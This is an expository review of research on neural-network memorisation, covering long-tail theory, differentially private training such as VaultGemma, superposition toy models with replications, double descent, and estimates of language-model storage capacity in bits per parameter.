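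On all three datasets, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On SST-2, removing the most memorised 30% lowered it by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference amounts to about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, averaged over five runs. The model, DistilBERT, had already learned from a large amount of other text, and Zheng and Jiang kept most of its layers fixed, so it had less to memorise than a network trained from scratch.

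The memorised sentences were unusual. In the most memorised tenth of the negative reviews, about 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. Many praised part of a film before condemning the whole. Such sentences may be useful because they are hard and help the model to separate the two classes, rather than because they represent rare subpopulations. Some SNLI examples are closer to Feldman's account. One of the most memorised relied on "keyboard" and "piano" meaning the same thing, a pair that appeared only twice in the training data. Zheng and Jiang did not match memorised examples to individual test examples, so their results support the theory less directly than the CIFAR-100 experiment does.

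### Penalising memorisation during training

A more recent experiment limits memorisation without removing any data, with mixed results. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every training image an extra label chosen at random. A small additional layer predicts this label from the network's final internal representation. Because the label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the representation identifies the individual image. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible labels, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Becker and colleagues then penalise the network for producing representations that allow the layer to predict these labels.

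On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels on every pass through the data, which left nothing to memorise, removed the improvement. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Near-duplicates in the test set explain part of this drop, since the penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without them.

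Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset covers its distribution thinly and hurts when coverage is good. Consistent with this, the penalty improved accuracy on ImageNet only when they trained on a large fraction of the images. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have very few training images, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images when the penalty was strong.

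The gain on ImageNet need not contradict Feldman and Zhang's results, because the two experiments measure different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the random-label score and the label-memorisation estimate was only 0.08. A representation can identify one particular sparrow photograph even if the network would have labelled that photograph "bird" without training on it. Discarding such detail and memorising the kiwi's label could both improve accuracy. Becker and colleagues object that the label-memorisation estimate can miss stored examples that have near-duplicates in the training set.

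The penalty also probably removes patterns shared by many images, as well as memorised examples, if it leaves a network unable to learn a class with 79 images. When Becker and colleagues penalised only the final layer, some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers. Penalising all 12 layers suppressed it much more thoroughly, but test accuracy no longer improved. The 1.5-point gain is therefore not evidence that a network does best with no memorisation at all.

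Memorisation was more clearly harmful on ImageNet with added wrong labels, where penalising it substantially improved test accuracy. This agrees with the theory, in which memorising labels helps less when they are unreliable.

### Memorised exceptions to a misleading rule

Memorisation can also reduce accuracy when every label is correct. Suppose that 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. A network may learn to classify the backgrounds, which are easier to recognise than the animals, and then memorise the cows on sand and the camels on grass. It fits the whole training set but gets new cows on sand wrong.

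Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how this can happen in a simple model. Each input has a part that depends on the animal, a stronger part that depends on the background, and many random numbers unique to that example. Without the random numbers, the model first learns the background and then has to learn the animal to get the exceptions right. When the random numbers are included, the model can use them to memorise the exceptions instead, and learning the animal would no longer reduce its training error. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear model's predictions on new inputs depend almost entirely on the background.

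They also tested a training method that gives more weight to examples that a network gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. On Waterbirds, where land and water backgrounds correspond to the grass and sand, it reduced memorisation scores and made them more even between common and uncommon combinations. But the method also changes which examples most influence training, so reduced memorisation may not fully explain the improvement.

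These results limit the theory's scope but do not refute it. Feldman's theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, whereas Bayat and colleagues study what happens when the link between animal and background changes. Even so, memorising an exception can stop a network from learning the rule that would have made memorisation unnecessary. The theorem does not account for this because it does not describe how a network learns.

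### Differentially private training

Under differential privacy with parameter ε, including one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a very small allowance called δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The usual training method is DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, it computes a gradient, which describes how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length (called clipping), sums the gradients, and adds random noise to the total.

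Feldman offered the lower accuracy of private networks as early evidence for his theory. In results from 2017, private networks reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, while the same models without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%.

Memorisation probably explains only part of the MNIST gap. Feldman and Zhang found that individual training examples strongly influenced just 0.33% of MNIST's test images, while the private network lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Even if the private network had misclassified all of those images, they would account for little more than a quarter of the loss. Weaker influences might explain some of the rest, but private training probably also makes networks worse at ordinary digits.

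Training with differential privacy now works for language models, but it greatly reduces their accuracy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was trained this way from the start. Its privacy guarantee, with ε = 2, applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4.

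This guarantee sets a strict limit for long passages. If a model would produce a certain 50 tokens with a probability of one in a billion billion without training on them, training on one sequence that contains them can raise that probability to at most about one in nine billion. The limit is much looser for a label, whose probability could still rise from 10% to about 74%. A sequence that occurs several times is less protected, because the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example.

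Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, although all the non-private Gemma models reproduced some. They also compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. The table's last column shows how much of Gemma 3's advantage over random guessing VaultGemma lacks. The accuracy of random guessing is taken to be one in four on HellaSwag and ARC-E, one in three on SIQA, and zero on TriviaQA.

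| Benchmark | Subject | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Specific facts | 11.2% | 39.8% | 72% |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of everyday scenes | 39.1% | 61.0% | 61% |
| ARC-E | Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 42% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | 20% |

Accuracy falls most on questions about specific facts and least on questions about social situations, which fits the idea that private training mainly affects rare information. But it falls nearly as much on HellaSwag, which mostly requires common knowledge, as on TriviaQA. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

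Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compare VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which used the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write Wikipedia articles and checked the claims against the originals. On science topics, about 50% of Gemma 2's claims were correct, compared with 40% of VaultGemma's. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 XL (39%), an older model whose training data predated the articles.

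### Privacy noise and common patterns

A private model may miss a fact because too few training sequences contain it, as the theory predicts. It may also miss a fact that many sequences contain, because clipping and noise slow down all learning. If 1,000 examples in a batch support the same change to the parameters, they can together contribute up to 1,000 times as much as a singleton, while the noise stays the same. The model can therefore still learn very common patterns, but moderately common ones may need more training than it receives. Larger batches reduce the problem, and VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences.

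Ramesh and colleagues show the slower learning with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a small set of these facts, repeating some more often than others. Without noise, a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text could recall facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise for an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

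A fact with 900 exposures is not rare, so the failure to learn it is weak evidence about the value of memorising singletons. The exact numbers would not apply to a model like VaultGemma, since the experiment used only a handful of facts at each frequency and large batches make the noise less damaging. But the results show that a drop in accuracy under differential privacy does not directly measure the accuracy lost by not memorising.

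Comparing accuracy losses across groups provides only weak evidence about whether memorisation improves accuracy. Feldman and Zhang cite earlier findings that private training harms under-represented groups most, as their theory predicts. But slower learning would produce a similar pattern, because a group with fewer examples contributes less to each batch and the noise obscures its patterns first.

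## How a small network stores training examples in superposition

Removing memorised photographs or sentences shows what they contribute to accuracy, but not how a network stores them. Henighan and colleagues studied this in a network small enough to draw. They began with the puzzle of how language models store the long passages they can recite. A network could give each passage its own neuron, active only for that passage, but it would soon run out of neurons. Because a model processes only one such passage at a time, the directions that represent different passages are never active together and can overlap, which makes passages ideal candidates for superposition.

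Each input in their task is a list of n = 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. Every feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They then scale the whole list to length 1, which means that its squares add up to 1. The network sees T such examples and learns to reproduce each one after squeezing it through m = 2 hidden numbers:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

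W is a table of weights with 2 rows and 10,000 columns, h is the hidden vector of two numbers, and b is a list of 10,000 adjustable constants called biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The error is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, so a network that always outputs zeros has an error of exactly 1. Training lasts 50,000 updates, each using all T examples, with mild weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

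The ReLU lets the network store more than two things in two dimensions. For instance, one feature could increase a single hidden number and another could decrease it. One output applies the ReLU to the number and the other applies it to the number's negative, so each output responds only to its own feature. The method fails only when both features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it recovers almost all the variance of both features as they become rarer, while a decoder without the ReLU misses at least half.

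### Why the examples hardly overlap

An example has about ten active features, since 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that a given feature is active in two particular examples is one in a million, so two examples share 0.01 features on average, and about 99% of pairs share none. The examples in those pairs are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. Pairs that share one feature have a dot product of only about 0.08 on average, compared with 1 for an example and itself.

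With five training examples, only about 50 of the 10,000 features are ever active, so the network learns nothing about the other 9,950. The ten features of each example always appear together, so there is no benefit to treating them separately. Five whole examples describe this training set as well as 50 features do, and more simply.

Henighan and colleagues plotted the columns of W, which show how the network represents individual features, and found them scattered irregularly. The hidden vectors of the training examples, however, formed regular polygons. The directions of these vectors are called data-point features because each represents a single training example. Occasionally a network got stuck with its examples on two circles of different sizes, which the team regards as a failure of optimisation.

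### Five examples in a pentagon

With T = 5, the hidden vectors h₁ to h₅ point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. To measure how much of the two-dimensional space each example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues define the dimensionality of example i as

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of hᵢ. An example whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, the squared cosines between one corner and all five are 1, 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. They add up to 2.5, so each example has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. For any regular polygon of T examples, the result is m/T, as if the examples had divided the two dimensions equally.

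Without the bias, the overlap between corners would spoil the output. Suppose that the examples are orthogonal and that each feature of example i has a column in W equal to hᵢ times the feature's value. When the network receives example j, it outputs the features of example i multiplied by hᵢ · hⱼ. If all the hidden vectors have length 1, the output contains example j at full strength, but also its two neighbours in the pentagon, each multiplied by cos 72°, or about 0.31.

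A negative bias can remove them. If each feature's bias is −c times its value in the example, every multiplier falls by c before the ReLU sets negative results to zero. Let L be the squared length of the hidden vectors. The multiplier for the correct example must be 1 after the subtraction, and the multiplier for its neighbours must be zero or less:

L − c = 1

L cos(2π/T) − c ≤ 0

Substituting c = L − 1 into the second line gives

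L ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

For T = 5, this is about 1.45 and c is about 0.45. The multipliers are 1.45 for the correct example, 0.45 for its neighbours and −1.17 for the two far corners. Subtracting c gives 1, 0 and −1.62, and the ReLU turns the last one into 0. The network returns the training example exactly, although it has compressed 10,000 numbers to two.

### Why more examples need larger weights

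As T grows, neighbouring corners move closer together and the network has to magnify the difference between them. For large T, the required squared length is about T²/(2π²), so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples it. The table gives the values for exactly orthogonal examples. Its last column is the sum of the squared weights in W, which equals T × L.

| Examples (T) | Angle between neighbours | Dimensionality | Squared length needed (L) | Sum of squared weights |
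|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.2 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 30 | 12° | 0.067 | 46 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.02 | 507 | 51,000 |

The solution also becomes fragile. With 30 examples, the multiplier is about 45.8 for the correct example and 44.8 for its neighbours, and the bias must subtract 44.8 from both. A 1% error in the larger number is almost half as big as the remaining signal. Henighan and colleagues point out that the network could store any number of orthogonal examples this way if its arithmetic were infinitely precise. A similar experiment in *Alternative Models of Superposition* showed no clear limit on storage when the inputs were orthogonal.

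In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at about T = 30 and became much shorter as the dataset grew further. Perfect reconstruction would need longer and longer vectors, so the larger polygons probably reproduced their examples only approximately. At T = 30, about four of the 435 pairs of examples also share a feature.

### From examples to features

With unlimited data, the same network represents features instead of examples. Five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the rest. Each of these five has a dimensionality somewhat below 0.4, because the small contributions of the other 9,995 features add up in the denominator.

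Henighan and colleagues trained networks on datasets of many sizes between these extremes, using four random datasets at each size. With up to several hundred examples, the networks stored data points in polygons. With about 5,000 or more, they stored general features. In between, neither examples nor features had a high dimensionality, and the geometry was hard to interpret. Average test loss, the error on new examples, rose in this middle range and then fell again, so for a while more data made the network worse. This is double descent with a growing dataset.

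The large-data networks generalise in the limited sense that they have learned true features of the data, but they still cannot reproduce most new examples. The five features in the pentagon account for only 0.05% of an average input's squared length, so learning them perfectly could lower the test loss from 1 to about 0.9995. By comparison, the loss rose to about 1.01 in the middle range.

The loss rises because a larger training set contains more of the features found in new examples. With T = 5, a new example has only about a 5% chance of containing any feature from the training set, so the output is usually close to zero and the loss is close to 1. With T = 700, about half of all the features have appeared in training, and a new example contains about five features that the network has stored as parts of different training examples. Large weights can turn this mixture into large, wrong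 outputs, which give a higher loss than zeros would.

The rise also occurred with more than two hidden dimensions, and training was more reliable with more than three. With four, the rise was larger when the team trained for longer or reduced the weight decay, and it disappeared when they raised the weight decay from 0.01 to 1.

### Two replications

Henighan and colleagues published their results with comments from outside researchers who had repeated the experiments. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three regimes but very different numbers.

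| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of data points begins to break down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Storage of general features begins | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in between | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, though the original team suspects a mismatch in some training setting. Jermyn considers them quantitative and says they do not affect the conclusions. This is reasonable for the conclusion that three regimes exist, but the height of the peak remains very uncertain.

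The bias in Jermyn's networks also behaved as in the polygon calculation, starting out smaller than the weights and becoming larger than them as the dataset grew. In the calculation's exact solution, the bias overtakes the weights at about seven examples (comparing the root of the summed squares).

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used a tenth as many features, each ten times more likely to be active. He found the same geometry and double descent, but the transition came at datasets a tenth of the size. Double descent also appeared when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU between the two layers, so the effect does not depend on the details of the original network.

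### What sets the transition

Jermyn varied the weight decay and found that the transition from storing examples to learning general features stayed at the same dataset size. Storing more examples takes larger weights, so if weight decay were what eventually stopped a network from storing them, stronger decay should have made general features appear at smaller dataset sizes.

Jermyn then tested whether the transition depends on how often each feature occurs. A network that has seen a feature only once can't separate it from the nine or so others in the same example, but it can after the feature has appeared several times alongside different ones. He trained networks on data with very different feature frequencies, and general features emerged when each feature had appeared roughly ten times. At the original frequency of one in 1,000, that takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the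 5,000 in the original experiment and the 20,000 in his replication. It also accounts for the earlier transition in Hobbhahn's experiment, where features were ten times as frequent.

The rule is approximate, and the curves for different frequencies lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn could not explain why the dimensionality of the features fell again as the dataset grew beyond the transition. His experiment also does not rule out an effect of weight decay on memorisation, because it tested when general features appear, not how accurately the network stores examples before then.

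### One example seen five times

A network can store data-point features and general features at once if some examples are repeated. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, and included one example five times. The network stored the repeated example as a corner of the pentagon, alongside four general features instead of the usual five. When he repeated several examples, each replaced another feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no general features. Examples that appeared only two or three times had no such effect.

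His rough explanation compares the reduction in error from each use of a direction. Suppose active features have a typical strength A. A general feature occurs in T × 0.001 examples, so learning it reduces the total error by about A × T × 0.001. An example contains n × 0.001 active features, and if it occurs R times, storing it reduces the error by about R × A × n × 0.001. Storing the example is worth more when

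R > T/n

For T = 30,000 examples and n = 10,000 features, the threshold is T/n = 3 occurrences, so an example that occurs five times is above it, but one that occurs two or three times is not. The argument leaves out constant factors, so only the proportions are meaningful. In Jermyn's experiments, the threshold was close to 0.4 × T/n when the dataset was large relative to the number of features, while smaller datasets needed more than T/n repetitions.

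Unlike the learner in Feldman's model, this network has limited storage. Its two dimensions can hold about five directions, so an example seen once among 30,000 competes for space with features that have each appeared about 30 times. Networks close to the boundary sometimes stored an example for part of training and then lost it. In the middle range of dataset sizes, some networks without repeated examples briefly learned general features but lost them by the end.

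### The peak in linear regression

Double descent often involves noisy labels, but the toy task has none, because the correct output is always the input. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why double descent can occur without noise.

Suppose someone predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and in the training data the number of rooms is almost exactly proportional to floor area. The data provide plenty of evidence about the effect of size, but very little about the effect of having more rooms at a given size. A regression will still estimate that second effect from the tiny departures from proportionality. If prices also depend on something the model cannot represent, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the model will then predict an absurd price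 for a new house with many small rooms.

The general formula for this part of the prediction error is

error = Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) × (x_test · vᵣ) × (uᵣ · E)

The sum runs over the independent directions vᵣ in which the training inputs vary. σᵣ measures how much they vary in that direction, and x_test · vᵣ measures how far the new input extends along it. E lists the errors that even the best possible linear model would make on the training examples, and uᵣ · E is the part of those errors that the regression fits using this direction. The error on the new input becomes very large only if the training data vary slightly in some direction, the new input extends far along it, and the best model has errors along it. When there are fewer examples than parameters, directions that the training data do not cover add a separate error.

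A direction with very small variation is most likely when the number of examples equals the number of parameters. With fewer examples, many directions have no variation, and the regression doesn't use them. With many more, the data vary substantially in every direction. When the two numbers are equal, usually only the last example gives information about the last direction, and that example is unlikely to extend far along it. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) finds the peak at the same point in simulations, both for linear regression and for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed.

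Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation by removing one factor at a time. They discarded the directions with little variation, confined the test inputs to directions the training data covered, or replaced the targets with values a linear model could predict perfectly. Each change eliminated the peak on a synthetic dataset and on real data about house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. Weight decay similarly works against small variations, which fits the finding that the peak disappeared in the toy network when weight decay was strong.

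They then apply this account to Henighan and colleagues' network. Even the best possible network of this kind makes errors, because two numbers cannot fully represent 10,000 features, and these errors can take the place of noise. This is plausible, but they did not measure the three factors in the toy network. The parameter count does not predict where the test loss peaks either. The network has 30,000 parameters, and its test loss peaks with far fewer examples than that, though each example supplies 10,000 target values instead of one.

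Schaeffer and colleagues also object to sharply contrasting data-point features with general ones. A linear regression with more parameters than examples can be written entirely in terms of dot products between examples, and it often predicts well on new data. But in the toy task, 99% of new examples have nothing in common with any particular stored one, so memorising an example has almost none of the link to accuracy on new examples that Feldman's argument needs.

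### Stored examples in other networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* that a two-layer network trained to remove noise from images can store examples without superposition. If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are sufficiently distinct, one locally optimal solution gives each image its own hidden unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of the image. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights instead captured patterns common to many faces.

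Their theory also covers datasets with both large and small groups of images, where the network can learn the general pattern of a large group while storing the members of a small one individually. Such a dataset is closer to a long tail than the Henighan task is, because the only common examples in that task are those that Jermyn repeated on purpose. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, memorised images produced activity concentrated in a few units, as the theory predicts, while activity for new images was more even.

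Chris Olah, one of Henighan's co-authors, looked for data-point features in a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. He modified the dimensionality formula to use the direction that best isolates each example from all the others. A few digits scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to look strange. He was tempted to interpret them as memorised examples, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

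Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, gives reasons to doubt that reading. The distribution of scores hardly changed between a randomly initialised network and a fully trained one, and digits that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards. Since an untrained network cannot have memorised anything, and the score uses only the hidden activations, not the labels, the score probably detects unusual inputs whether or not the network has memorised them. Hobbhahn remained convinced that it measures something meaningful.

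A data-point feature can also come from the tool used to inspect a network. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate one layer of the first with as few active units as possible, so that people can interpret the units. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes absolute values and memorises nothing. When a single input made up 5% of the transcoder's training data, the transcoder developed a unit for that input. The repetition and the pressure for sparse activity together produced this unit, which let the transcoder handle the repeated input with fewer active units. Finding such a unit in a transcoder therefore doesn't prove that the original network stores the example.

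### Recognising valid name pairs

A later toy task shows that a network can memorise a list without giving each entry its own direction. The network receives a first name and a last name and has to output whether they belong to the same famous athlete. "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" are valid pairs, while "Peyton Ruth" is not. No rule connects the names, so the network has to memorise which pairs are valid.

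Researchers built one solution by hand that uses superposition. It gives each of eight athletes a different three-digit binary code and assigns two neurons to each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. A neuron activates only if the athletes' codes for the first name and the last name both have its value at that digit. A valid pair activates three neurons, while an invalid pair differs in at least one digit and activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Each neuron helps recognise four athletes. The number of neurons grows only with the length of the code, so 64 athletes, which need a six-digit code, require only 12 neurons.

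When the researchers trained a network with six neurons on the task, some of its neurons worked roughly like this, but others used a method the researchers did not expect. The network gave each first name a number and the matching last name its negative. If Babe is 1, Ruth is −1, Peyton is 2 and Manning is −2, the valid pairs sum to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" sums to 1. Two neurons, one for positive totals and one for negative totals, can detect every invalid pair. In principle, they can handle any number of athletes if no two athletes share a first or last name and the arithmetic is precise enough.

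The subtraction method stores the pairs in the weights, but every valid pair produces zero hidden activity. That activity therefore contains no data-point feature for Babe Ruth, and a later layer could not use the result to look up his sport. To identify which pair it has recognised, a network would have to produce different hidden activity for each one, as the binary code does.

Other small networks memorise in ways nobody has fully explained. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, boristhebrave (2025) trained a small network on a table of random bits and found the answers spread over all its neurons. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best hand-built solution.

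### Equal frequencies, unpredictable examples and one layer

All 10,000 features in the Henighan task are equally frequent, so there is no long tail of rare ones. When the dataset reaches about 10,000 examples, nearly every feature has appeared often enough for the network to learn it, and the network no longer needs to store examples. If the features followed a Zipf distribution, common ones would soon have appeared ten times, while many rare ones would have appeared once or not at all. Jermyn's rule suggests that a network with enough room would then learn the common features and store some examples containing rare ones, but his experiments did not test this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varies the frequencies in a similar network, but it generates new data at every step, so the network never sees the same example twice.

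The features are also independent, so one part of an example can't be used to predict the rest. In ordinary text, features are correlated. A language model can predict most of a news report from its knowledge of English and may need to store only a name and a date. Correlations can also change the geometry. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network trained on Wikipedia text that arranges the months in a circle because of how the words occur together. An example made of familiar, correlated features might therefore need only a small correction to directions the network already has, rather than a direction of its own.

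The toy network has a single hidden layer and only has to copy its input, whereas a language model reciting a passage must recognise the opening and then produce different text, one token at a time. Henighan and colleagues suggest that a data-point feature in such a model might respond to a particular sequence of tokens and raise the probability of the next one. Several layers could build that response in stages and share the early stages between passages with similar openings. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account of memorisation extends to real models.

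## Storage capacity and double descent in language models

In the toy network, test loss rose and then fell as the dataset grew and the network moved from storing whole examples to storing features. Morris and colleagues found a similar curve in language models. They also measured how many bits of information about its training data a model can hold, which the toy experiments did not measure.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

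A language model gives any text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. A compression program can use these probabilities to encode a text with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, known as its code length. A text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A model that has kept information about a text gives it a higher probability, so its code is shorter.

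General knowledge of the language also shortens the code. To remove its effect, Morris and colleagues use a second model, called the reference model, to represent what anyone could know about the text from the general distribution. The unintended memorisation of a text x is its code length under the reference model minus its code length when the trained model is also available:

unintended memorisation = −log₂ p_ref(x) − [−log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_trained(x))]

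The formula takes the larger probability because someone with both models would use the one that gives the shorter code. The result is therefore never negative.

Suppose the training data contain "The clinic's door code is 4071". The reference model needs 30 bits to encode the words. It gives all 10,000 codes equal probability, so the number takes another 13.3 bits, for a total of 43.3. The trained model also needs 30 bits for the words, but it gives the correct number a probability of 0.8, which takes only 0.3 bits. Its total is 30.3, so the unintended memorisation is 13 bits, nearly all the information in the door code. The trained model's ability to predict English doesn't count, because the reference model has it too.

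### Random strings

Measuring memorisation of random strings requires no reference model, because the experimenter knows their true distribution. Morris and colleagues drew the 64 tokens in each string uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits. Any code shorter than 704 bits therefore showed memorisation. They trained GPT-2-type models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each on datasets of increasing size.

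The total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. It could memorise all of a 1,000-string dataset, but if it trained on 20,000 strings, it would still hold about 3.6 million bits in total, an average of 180 bits per string.

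Mean capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models that used 16-bit numbers (bf16) and 3.83 for models that used 32-bit numbers (fp32). Doubling the space for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. Both figures are lower bounds, since models might store more with a better training method.

### Replications and rival estimates

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters that had already learned from Wikipedia text. When they trained all its parameters on random strings, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure is close to the earlier one for 32-bit models, and storage was still rising slowly at that point.

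They also froze the model and trained only small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored about 50% more than those on the attention layers, which carry information between positions. Capacity per parameter therefore varies even within one model.

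Other experiments, such as boristhebrave's table of random bits, use different data and tests of success and give lower figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used invented facts with the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". They searched for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that could recall every fact correctly.

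Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on short inputs with random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random 100-bit strings whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution.

| Experiment | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters trained | Random strings | Any reduction in code length | 3.95 |
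| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Any reduction in code length | 3.51–3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | All facts correct | 2.04–2.19 on larger datasets |
| boristhebrave | Table of random bits | All entries correct | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Any reduction in code length | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings with Zipf frequencies | Strings with 90% of bits predicted correctly | 0.5–1 |

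The test of success probably explains part of the gap between 2 and 3.6. A model needs spare capacity to store all its data perfectly, but it can use its full capacity if partial storage is allowed. Tan and colleagues saw this in an adapter for a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training on 800 strings, the adapter stored 98% of their information, or 1.0 bits per parameter. After training on 3,200, it stored only 54%, but this was 2.2 bits per parameter.

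Training time also matters, especially near the capacity limit. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to fit random labels grew roughly exponentially with the share of capacity the labels would take up. Their formula gives about 37 passes for a dataset that fills a tenth of a model's capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half. In Nguyen and colleagues' longer runs, the rarest strings had only about 42 exposures on average, which may be one reason their figure is so low.

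Basareh and colleagues similarly argue that the 3.6-bit experiment tuned too few training settings, and that its fixed number of steps gave each string fewer exposures as the dataset grew. But the experiment ran for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so even in a dataset of 100,000 strings, each string was seen about 20,000 times. Better training should also raise the estimate, yet Basareh and colleagues' carefully tuned experiment gave a lower one, although it used a stricter test.

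They also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In their experiments, the number of facts a one-layer transformer could store grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. But this result doesn't count the parameters in the embedding table, which holds one such list for every entity and so grows as entities are added.

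The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The network outside the table had only 4,617 parameters, so storing everything there would take about 152 bits per parameter. A 32-bit number cannot hold that much, so most of the information must have been in the table, which had 99% of the parameters. Averaged over all parameters, the dataset comes to 2.18 bits per parameter.

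In another test, they kept 9,216 facts but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 by using more relations. The table's share of the parameters fell from 99% to about a quarter, but the widths they report still imply about 1.8 bits per parameter. Their results therefore fit a capacity roughly proportional to the total number of parameters.

### Web text and the choice of reference model

Morris and colleagues then ran the same experiment on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens and removed duplicates. Nobody knows the true distribution of web text, so here the measurement does need a reference model. They used two. One was the same size as the model being measured but was trained on much more text. The other, which they call an oracle, was whichever model compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger.

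As the training set grew, unintended memorisation measured against the oracle rose at first, while a small model could learn more about its few training texts than the oracle had. It fell once the model relied mainly on general patterns, because the oracle had learned those patterns better.

A strong reference model can hide memorised details. Suppose an oracle predicts English so well that it needs only 20 bits for the words in the sentence about the clinic. Its total is then 33.3 bits and the trained model's is still 30.3, so measured memorisation drops from 13 bits to 3, although the trained model predicts the door code just as well as before. If the trained model needed 34 bits for the words, measured memorisation would be zero.

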